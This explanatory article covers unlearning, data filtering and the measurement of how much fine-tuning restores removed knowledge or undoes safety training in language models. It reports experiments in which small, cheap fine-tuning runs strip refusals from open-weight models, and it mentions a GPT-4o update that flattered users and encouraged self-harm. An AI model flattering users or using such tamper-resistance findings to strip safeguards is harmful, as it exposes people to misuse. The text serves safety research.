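# The cost of relearning a capability removed from an AI model

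## What does it mean to remove a capability from a model?

Relearning cost is the amount of further training needed to restore an ability that developers have removed from an AI model. Most research on it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn things from their training text that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and developers try either to remove that knowledge or to stop the model from revealing it. But anyone who has a copy of the model can train it further. If a little training restores the ability, the developers' work gave little protection, so researchers measure how much training is needed, in examples, computation or money.

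### How a model stores what it knows

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. According to Thinking Machines Lab's article *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), leading models have more than a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens.

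During training, facts tend to end up in the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks that recur throughout the network, though nobody chooses where each one is stored. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simplified example in which one unit in such a block responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another represents "in San Francisco", and a large weight between them makes the second active whenever the first is. The block does this for many facts at once, and in a real network a fact is usually spread over many weights that also serve other facts.

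Language models store information densely, which is one reason to expect that removing a single subject without disturbing neighbouring ones will be difficult. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random data, which a network can only memorise, and found that they could store at most about 3.6 bits per weight. An earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li, summarised in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), is about 2 bits. At those rates, a model with 8 billion weights can hold roughly 2 to 3.6 gigabytes. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the rate at which language models store facts as information-theoretically optimal.

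Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a much smaller set of data. In its full form it updates every weight, and it usually needs about ten times as many accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) as running the model does, since the training program has to keep several extra numbers in memory for each weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way around most of this. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a correction to it:

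W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant, B is a tall thin matrix and A is a short wide one, and training changes only A and B. In GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, a square matrix with 12,288 rows and columns has about 151 million entries. At rank 4, B has four columns and A has four rows, so together they have 98,304 entries. B starts out as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves the same as the original. Hu and colleagues used this method to cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the size of the file that stores the result from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

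LoRA mainly reduces the memory and hardware needed for fine-tuning. It reduces computation much less, to about 67% of full fine-tuning's, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but falls behind once the data exceed what the adapter (the pair A and B) can hold. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, which is a reason to test any safeguard against both.

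### Four ways to make a model lose an ability

After pretraining, developers give a model safety training by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or on pairs of answers with the better one marked. They aim to change how the model responds without trying to delete what it knows. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined how this training affects the weights of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three models fresh from pretraining already refused between 16% and 48% of harmful requests, and a mechanism occupying less than 1% of the parameters was enough to produce refusals. When Yu and colleagues put one of the three through safety training, the mechanism changed gradually, with each version sharing 78% to 98% of its parts with the one before. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), some experiments fit the idea that safety training alters refusal more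 readily than knowledge, but they do not establish that it changes only style.

Unlearning also usually starts from a pretrained model, and here the developer does want the knowledge gone. It requires a forget set, the material the model should lose, and a retain set, on which it should stay as good as before. One simple method, gradient difference, adjusts the weights to minimise

−L(forget) + α·L(retain)

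where L is the model's prediction error and α sets how much weight the retain set gets. The effect is to train the model backwards on the one set and forwards on the other. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced another method, which has since become a standard object of tests: Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It changes the weights so that text on the forbidden subject produces scrambled activity inside the network, while other text produces much the same activity as before. Neither method deletes any weights.

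What a model forgets depends heavily on the forget set, the documents chosen for it to forget. Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, tried to stop models from reciting particular songs and books. When they chose the documents by matching words or exact strings, the models often kept reciting. A forget set chosen with the evaluation in mind stopped nearly all of the recitation, but it also made the models worse on material they weren't meant to forget.

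Pruning deletes parts of a trained network, by setting weights to zero or removing whole neurons or layers. The selective pruning method of *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) scores each neuron by its importance to the unwanted ability relative to its importance for everything else, then removes the highest-scoring neurons. The method needs very little data or computation. It works to the extent that abilities depend on separate neurons, and the experiments found some such specialisation. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) objects that the effect of such pruning on a model's overall capabilities remains unknown.

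Data filtering acts before any of this, by removing text from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter to remove biology text that might help with weapons. A list of keywords let through about 92% of the pretraining documents. In the full version of the filter, a small language model judged the rest and discarded those it classed as dangerous; a stricter version discarded everything the keywords had caught. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A model trained on the remaining documents never encodes the text the filter removed in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that it can still use such information when a user pastes it into the prompt. Filtering also doesn't help with an existing model, because the developer has to pretrain again from the beginning. Some newer work combines approaches; *DETER*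 (2026), for example, filters the training documents and also suppresses the unwanted subject during pretraining.

### Suppression and removal

A developer might apply unlearning to the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, then ask the model for the year. The model might decline to answer, give 1951, or produce gibberish. In each case the weights may still contain 1948, in the sense that some other question or further training would bring it out. If they do, the knowledge is suppressed. The developer has removed it only if the weights no longer contain the year at all.

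Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use this example to make the distinction exact. Imagine a second world, the same as ours except that the founding year was 1949. In each world a developer trains a model on that world's text and then unlearns the date. The two sets of weights will differ somewhat in any case, because training involves chance. The test is whether they differ predictably because of the year. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after training, and U the unlearning procedure, so that U(θ) stands for the weights afterwards. The procedure has fully removed the fact if and only if

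I(U(θ), Y) = 0

The quantity I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. When two years are equally likely, learning which one is correct provides one bit. An ideal investigator with access to every weight could always determine the year if I equals 1, but would do no better than chance if I equals 0.

The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess. General knowledge is enough to rule out that the WHO was founded a million years ago, and no unlearning method should have to erase that. It is also impossible to check directly, since there is no second world to train in. What researchers can do is try to get the fact back. Success shows that the weights still held it, provided the attempt did not itself supply the answer, while failure leaves open that a cleverer attempt would have worked. (For facts learned in pretraining,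 Deeb and Roger's own attempts recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy.)

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, defend an older standard of a different kind. If D is the training data and F the forget set, exact unlearning means that the resulting weights have the same probability distribution as those of a model trained from scratch on D without F. This is rarely attainable for a large model, so researchers usually accept a distance between the two distributions that is below some tolerance. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for this standard and describe most of what is now called that as suppression, obfuscation, editing or refusal.

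A model can meet Yoon and colleagues' standard without meeting Deeb and Roger's. Suppose the forget set is an encyclopedia entry on the WHO, and a newspaper article elsewhere in the training data repeats a date from it. A model that exactly matches one trained without the entry would meet the first standard but still contain the date. That may be fine for a copyright claim over the entry but not for dangerous knowledge, where Deeb and Roger's definition seems more useful. In practice, removal can also be partial. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, adds a middle level at which a method has weakened the knowledge inside the network without eliminating it, and describes true forgetting in large models as an open problem.

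Models often fail to state facts that they encode, even when nobody has tried to suppress those facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to the answer, and as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. (A model may say correctly where the band Oasis played its first gig, yet fail when asked which band first played at that club.) GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a simple classifier could identify the right answer from a model's internal activity, although the model practically never produced it in a great many attempts.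 So even many wrong answers are weak evidence that the weights lack a fact.

### Facts, skills and willingness

"Capability" covers several things, and there is no reason to expect them all to take the same amount of training to relearn. A fact such as a founding year is precise and comes from a small number of documents. A skill such as programming is learned from a vast number of documents and does not divide into independent pieces, which is why Deeb and Roger say their test cannot cover it. A model can also keep a skill after losing the examples that taught it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on a dataset of mathematical reasoning that its developer had no right to use. After unlearning, the model might fail every question from that dataset but still solve other hard problems using the ability it gained from the data.

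Removing a model's willingness to answer is different from removing its knowledge. A model that has learned a fact but declines to give it needs only a change in behaviour, whereas a model that never learned the fact has to be taught it. Results from data filtering fit this distinction. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering gave lasting protection against models learning biological knowledge, while models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxicity were not consistently harder to turn toward harmful behaviour. They hypothesise that a model can acquire a propensity like rudeness or compliance from almost any data because it requires no precise information, but this has had little direct testing.

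Many of the experiments on dangerous knowledge use a test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Experts wrote the questions about precursors to hazardous knowledge, components of it and closely related topics, but left out sensitive material. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

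Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but that a high score does not mean a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. That first inference is reasonable for a model that never saw the material. It is much weaker after unlearning, since a model that only suppresses the knowledge would also score low, and Yoon and colleagues accordingly class WMDP as a measure of suppression. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, so they built a subset of 868 questions by discarding those that other models could answer from the options alone.

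### Models that anyone can download

Suppression may be good enough while a model stays on its developer's servers. The developer can screen inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, close accounts, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a withdrawal. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version.

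OpenAI could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b because it is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. It had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The developer of such a model cannot see what people do with their copies or recall them, and users can switch off any filter that came with it. They can also fine-tune it on any data, including text on the subject the developer tried to remove. Tamper resistance is a safeguard's ability to withstand such changes. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that a developer can at most hope to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome enough.

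## How is the cost of relearning measured?

Researchers measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore a removed capability by doing the fine-tuning themselves. They train the model on material about the missing subject, test it at intervals, and plot its score against the amount of training so far. This plot is called a relearning curve, and a steep rise means the capability returns after little training.

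Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) drew such curves in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with the aim of then removing the Korean. They also pretrained a second model of the same design on the English alone, then trained the first to copy the second's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by its outputs, the first model had lost its Korean. They then fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, each step being one update of the weights based on one batch of text. The first model learned Korean much faster than the second.

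A researcher can summarize a relearning curve as either the score reached after a fixed amount of training or the amount of training needed to reach a target score. Only the second number is a relearning cost, and it depends on the target and the test. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left virus proteins out of the pretraining data of models that predict missing amino acids in proteins. They counted a filtered model as recovered once fine-tuning had brought its score level with that of a model of the same size pretrained on the unfiltered data. A model with 650 million parameters needed over three times as much computation to recover at predicting missing amino acids in virus proteins as at predicting the effects of mutations in them. Maiwald and colleagues tested most models every 500 steps,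 so each cost is a range between the last test before the model recovered and the first test after. They tested the largest model only four times, and the top of its range is 1.7 times the bottom.

A model's score before fine-tuning is a poor predictor of how quickly it will relearn. In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021), Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton taught small networks to recognise one pair of image classes, then another pair, then the first pair again. They compared four optimisers, the rules that turn a network's errors into changes in its weights. On handwritten digits, networks trained with RMSProp kept the most accuracy on the first task while learning the second, but those trained with plain gradient descent had the largest speedup when relearning the first. On pictures of clothing, plain gradient descent again gave the largest speedup, even though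 every network's accuracy on the first task had fallen below 0.1%.

### Units of effort

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens. Each token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. So

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷

or 0.48 exaFLOPs, an exaFLOP being a billion billion operations. The H100, a chip that many AI developers use, can do at most 989 trillion operations a second at the precision usual in training. Real training runs reach only part of that speed. Maiwald and colleagues assume 34%, and a price of 4 dollars an hour. On those assumptions the run takes about 1,430 seconds, or 0.4 hours, and costs 1.60 dollars.

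The formula leaves out some of the computation in attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. Maiwald and colleagues add 12 × layers × context length × width for each token to account for it. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, processing passages of 500 tokens, this adds less than 2% to the formula's estimate.

The same run looks very different from one unit to the next:

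| Unit | Size of the run | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 20,000 passages of 500 tokens | How often the model sees each passage |
| Tokens | 10 million | The size of the model |
| Steps | 625, with 32 passages in each | The size of the batch, unless stated |
| Computation | 0.48 exaFLOPs | The work of finding data and good settings |
| Money | 1.60 dollars | The same work, and changes in chip prices |
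| Share of pretraining | One millionth, after pretraining on 10 trillion tokens | How much of the pretraining concerned the subject |

Steps are the most common unit in published experiments and probably the most misleading. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps, and Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned theirs for 5,000. But the 5,000-step runs used 1.31 billion tokens and the 10,000-step runs used 305 million, because the batches in Maiwald and colleagues' protein experiments were more than eight times as large. A published training budget can also exceed the cost of relearning. When O'Brien and colleagues compared earlier fine-tuning tests, they listed the full length of each run, including runs that had continued well past the point of success.

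Counting tokens avoids the problem of batch size but understates the computation that large models need. In the protein experiments, a model with 3 billion parameters used 4.1 times as much computation per token as one with 650 million, so Maiwald and colleagues report computation. Some earlier work measured relearning in seconds, which vary with the hardware. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) argues that seconds also give little insight into how the model learns.

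Measuring relearning as a share of pretraining is useful for comparing it with the effort of building a model from scratch, but the share shrinks when a developer pretrains for longer. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained for 150,000 steps, and the protein fine-tuning came to about 0.4% of pretraining. If they had pretrained for 500,000 steps, as the developers of the original models did, the same fine-tuning would have been about 0.12%.

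Money is the easiest unit to understand, but the usual figure covers only renting chips for one successful run. Twenty trial runs to find good settings would raise the $1.60 to $32, which is still trivial. Finding and preparing the data could add much more, and Maiwald and colleagues leave that cost out of their estimates. They consider the omission reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public, but say it may not be for other kinds of data. It seems especially doubtful for a subject whose key documents are secret or scattered.

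### Savings and the never-trained baseline

Even a careful figure in dollars or exaFLOPs doesn't show whether a safeguard removed anything. If a model regains its knowledge of biology after 300 steps of fine-tuning, the training may have uncovered knowledge it still had, or may have taught it the subject again from good material. Deeb and Roger consider this the main weakness of relearning time as a test of unlearning, and say that researchers have lacked a reliable baseline to compare it with.

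Psychologists have had a way of making the comparison since 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he had timed himself learning and relearning lists of syllables. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, write his savings score as

Q = (L − Lₜ) / L

where L is the effort of learning something the first time and Lₜ the effort of relearning it after a time t. If relearning takes as long as learning did, Q is 0. If it takes half as long, Q is 0.5, and if no relearning is necessary, Q is 1.

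For a person, L is the time the first learning session took. A language model has no such record, because it learned biology from documents scattered through trillions of tokens. L instead comes from a never-trained baseline, a comparable model that never learned the ability. The baseline gets the same fine-tuning as the model under test, and L is the effort it needs to reach the target. Suppose an unlearned model reaches the target in 50 steps. If the baseline needs 1,000, Q is 0.95 and nearly all the original learning has survived in some usable form. If the baseline needs 60, Q is 0.17 and the 50 steps mostly reflect how easy the subject is to teach.

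In the Korean experiment, the English-only model was the baseline. As a further control, Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the English-only model. This network learned Korean at about the same speed as the baseline, so the copying had not caused the head start of the model that once knew Korean. That head start probably came from what remained in the model's old weights.

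Some unlearning researchers already use the Anamnesis Index, which is closely related to the savings score. It divides the time the unlearned model takes to relearn the forgotten data by the time a model trained from scratch without that data takes to learn it, so it equals Lₜ/L, or 1 − Q. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), values far below 1 suggest that information remains in the model. *CovarNav* (2023) treats 1 as ideal and warns that a value well above 1 may indicate heavy changes to the weights. In that case Q is negative, meaning the unlearned model takes longer to learn the data than a model that never saw it.

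A never-trained baseline has to be pretrained, which is affordable at 100 million parameters but very expensive for a leading model. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, avoided this expense by inventing facts that no pretrained model could know, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. Zhou taught such facts to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained it on a stream of other facts until it had partly forgotten them, and then taught them again. For comparison, another copy of the model saw the words "Myrorak" and "zoridium" equally often but never together, so that familiarity with the words would not be mistaken for savings in relearning.

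Facts the model had learned before took about 0.69 fewer updates to relearn than facts it had seen only in pieces. Entirely new facts took 3.7 to 4.0 updates, so prior learning reduced the number of updates by about 18%. This estimate is rough because Zhou ran the experiment with three random seeds, and for one of them the uncertainty range around the percentage included zero. It also concerns ordinary forgetting of facts taught briefly, so it doesn't show how much of a subject learned in pretraining would survive deliberate unlearning.

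Murre and Chessa show that Q has a simple meaning under one condition. Suppose that every minute of study adds the same amount, ν, to the strength of a memory. First learning then builds a strength of νL. If a fraction f of it survives, relearning has to supply the rest:

νL = fνL + νLₜ

Rearranging gives Q = f, so the savings score equals the share of the memory that survived. If learning is not steady, the sizes of two savings scores are hard to compare.

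Neural networks usually learn quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose every 100 steps halve a model's distance from perfect accuracy, and an unlearned model starts at half the baseline's distance, so it is always 100 steps ahead. If the baseline reaches the target in 200 steps, the unlearned model needs 100, and Q is 0.5. With a stricter target that takes the baseline 400 steps, the same unlearned model needs 300, and Q is 0.25. Publishing both learning curves is therefore safer than publishing a single score.

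### Misleading results

A damaged model can look resistant to relearning. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They then fine-tuned nearly all the resulting models on 50 documents from the forget set, going through them five times. Before unlearning, the model scored 69.8% on the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, and 65.7% on questions about unrelated subjects. Three of the methods show how differently the test can turn out:

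| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after fine-tuning | Other subjects after unlearning | Other subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 28.7% |
| ATU | 69.8% | 70.5% | 65.7% | 66.5% |

A small gain after fine-tuning means little unless one knows how the model scored before fine-tuning and what else it can still do. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity on the forbidden subject, left the rest of the model nearly intact, and fine-tuning restored almost all of the biology. Gradient ascent, which trains the model backwards on the forget set, looks far more durable on the biology scores alone. But it had lowered the model's scores on everything to close to the 25% expected from guessing, so there was hardly a working model left to fine-tune. ATU also shows almost no recovery, because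 it had not removed any knowledge.

Zhou had the same problem. One method of overwriting the invented facts made the model that had learned them almost indistinguishable from its comparison copy, but only by reducing both to guessing. Zhou excluded it because savings measured at that point "would mean nothing". The damage is not always permanent. After gradient ascent had wrecked another model, Zephyr-7B, Ataee and Triantafillou gave it the same fine-tuning, and it regained an average of 16.5 percentage points on biology and cybersecurity.

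Repairing a damaged model can also look like recovering the removed knowledge. In 2026 a researcher fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology. One version, unlearned by gradient difference, rose from 26.4% to 54.1% on the WMDP biology questions and from 24.9% to 54.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. The model had most likely regained its general ability to answer questions, which the biology score alone would not have shown.

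A model can also score well on multiple-choice questions without being able to write a sensible sentence about the answer, because the scoring program usually compares only the probabilities that the model gives to the four options. The same researcher restored some biology scores without fine-tuning, by blocking a pattern in the models' internal activity, and then read what two of the models wrote on questions where their answers had changed. Only 40% of the recovered answers from one model and 47% from the other came with reasoning that supported them. The other explanations contradicted the answer or didn't support it.

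On questions that the two models had answered correctly all along, only 60% to 63% of the explanations were coherent. Damage from the unlearning therefore caused much of the incoherence, so the result doesn't mean that more than half of the recovery was an illusion. The samples were also small. Still, a model that picks the right option and then argues for a different one is less useful to an attacker than its score suggests.

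Fine-tuning can also raise a model's test score without restoring the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. A version of Llama-3.1-8B that learned to do this but relearned no biology would seem to have regained 47% of the gap between guessing and its original score of 69.8%. Deeb and Roger note that some WMDP questions draw on the same information, so training on one can reveal the answer to another. They built a version of the test with less overlap, and they score a model only on facts left out of its fine-tuning. Comparison with a never-trained baseline guards against both errors, because the same fine-tuning would raise the baseline's score too.

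The errors described so far affect the score, while the effort on the curve's other axis depends on how well the researchers fine-tune. Better fine-tuning might restore the capability with less effort, so a successful experiment gives only an upper limit on the cost of relearning, and a failed one doesn't show that relearning takes more effort than the researchers spent.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes how Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise and TAR, two ways of training a model so that harmful fine-tuning will fail. They repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds, and also tried changing the training software, the schedule of learning rates (which set the size of the adjustments to the weights), the wording of the prompts or the data. Such changes were enough to overturn the conclusions of the original tests. An attacker can make any of them, and can also train for longer.

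Careful researchers therefore search over settings. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the highest score any of them reached at each point on the curve. Ataee and Triantafillou deliberately used a single setting for every model. They claim only to rank the methods under equal treatment, and acknowledge that stronger fine-tuning would recover more. The baseline needs as thorough a search as the model under test. If researchers tune the settings for an unlearned model and reuse them on the baseline, the baseline may learn more slowly than it could have, which would make the savings score too high.

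## How little fine-tuning undoes safety training?

Refusal is the easiest safeguard to remove because the model still has the knowledge to answer and has only learned which requests to turn down. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples of compliance can be enough to reverse this.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the internal activity at each layer of a model favoured words typical of a refusal over words typical of a compliant answer. In the safety-trained model, the refusal signal was stronger in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the refusal signal still rose through the network, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher. A few safety examples then restored the refusals. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning broke the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, but left the recognition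 largely intact. This fits a wider view that fine-tuning changes little of what a model learned in pretraining.

### The experiments of 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI kept on its own servers but let customers fine-tune. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions that were not in the training data, and GPT-4 scored the responses for harm from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5. This rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because a vague or useless answer is neither a refusal nor a 5.

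| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because Qi and colleagues used different standing instructions to the model with each dataset.)

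Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning the Llama model on the same ten examples took five updates of the weights. Qi and colleagues estimate that the developers had used thousands or millions of examples for the safety training.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) got a similar result on a model ten times as large, and they counted refusals directly. Before fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, or 95%. Afterwards it refused 5, or 0.6%. Lermen and colleagues used one chip and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. The fine-tuned model also complied with most of 103 requests involving copyright, a subject the training examples did not cover, so the fine-tuning seems to have weakened refusal in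 general.

The price of removing safety training soon fell. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) did it for Llama 3 8B in 5 minutes for under $0.50, and for the 70B version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. These figures cover only chip rental, and Volkov reused existing training data, so the real drop from Lermen and colleagues' $200 is smaller than it looks.

Only one person has to do the fine-tuning, because Volkov's method produces a file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their own copy of the model. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports one toolmaker's own count of more than 3,500 modified models and 13 million downloads.

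### Harmless fine-tuning

The last two rows of Qi and colleagues' results are in some ways more surprising. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of instructions with helpful answers, the kind of data people use to make a model more useful. One pass through either dataset raised the harmfulness rate to between 12% and 32%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse.

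Newer experiments have found the same effect, sometimes a much larger one. Guo and colleagues' safety-trained models initially gave almost no unsafe answers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, up to 85.7% of their answers were unsafe, although accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but less than harmful data did. Qi and colleagues found that larger adjustments to the weights and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse.

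Developers probably can't protect safety training by screening out the fine-tuning examples that conflict with it most. Some researchers had attributed the damage to a few unusual examples in each dataset, whose effect on the weights happens to run against the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the examples that conflicted most with safety training, on those that conflicted least, and on a random selection, and all three did comparable damage.

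Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data helps somewhat. When Qi and colleagues added 250 to 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to about 20–22%, still well above the original 5.5%. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this kind of unintended weakening as an accident risk. For example, a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its customer-service records could weaken the model's refusals and not notice unless it tested them.

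### Current open-weight models

Larger and newer models have not proved harder to change. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with up to 405 billion parameters on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, and the fine-tuned ones with up to 95%. Fine-tuning hardly changed their accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest. Fifty-one examples could not have taught a model that much biology, so the models must already have had the knowledge.

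Dombrowski and colleagues estimate what they call effective dangerous capability by multiplying a model's accuracy by the share of requests it complies with. A model with 85% accuracy scores 0.04 if it complies with 5% of requests and 0.81 if it complies with 95%. For a model with 55% accuracy, the score rises only from 0.03 to 0.52, so the more accurate a model is, the more its developer relies on refusals. The product is a rough measure because, as they acknowledge, a model that answers harmless questions correctly may do worse on dangerous ones.

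Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI gave it further training that rewarded compliance (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The model's refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its score on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. The paper doesn't give the cost of this training.

Their results also illustrate why testing only the released version can mislead. On one set of long-form biology questions it scored zero, because it refused to answer. A version trained both to comply and to be better at biology scored above the human experts. (OpenAI still judged that this version fell short of its threshold for high biological risk.)

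All these experiments compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, followed 11 models with up to 8 billion parameters through 500 steps of fine-tuning on mostly biological text, testing them at the start and then every 100 steps. At each test they calculated

score = (1 − accuracy on WMDP biology) × average accuracy on three general tests

and they took the area under the resulting curve, which amounts to averaging the score over the run. Suppose two models both start at 0.4 and end at 0.1, but one holds out until step 400 and the other collapses by step 100. A comparison of start and finish would rate them equal. By the area measure the first gets 0.37 and the second 0.13.

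Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini had the highest result, 0.358. Size made no consistent difference, as the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 0.334, higher than both the 0.6-billion (0.277) and 4-billion (0.284) versions. The lowest result came from a version of Llama 3 8B with training meant to resist tampering, which had lost most of its general ability. Scores did not fall steadily, and some models partly recovered for a while, so a single test at the end may be unrepresentative. Some of this movement may be noise, as each test had only 100 questions. Small differences in rank mean little, because halving the batch size changed the result for Llama 3.1 8B by 0.022, more than the gap between third place and fifth.

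A more basic limitation of TamperTest for studying safety training is that it measures knowledge of biology, not refusal. WMDP questions are harmless in themselves and models rarely refuse them, so a model can score well simply by knowing little biology. The 100-step interval between tests is also too long for tracking refusals, since Qi and colleagues' Llama model had lost many of its refusals after five steps. Refusals would need to be tested after every step or two, and such tests would be useful.

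### Damage to other abilities

Lermen and colleagues found no sign that removing a 70B model's refusals made it less capable, which would have made it less useful for causing harm. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, went from 62% to 63%, and its score on a test of common-sense reasoning went from 82% to 83%.

Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, found considerable damage in six newer models after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 100 of them harmful:

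| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Average loss on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.4% | 24.6% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98.4% | 24.9% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 81.2% | 34.8% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45.4% | 21.7% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 39.3% | 28.8% | 14.9% |

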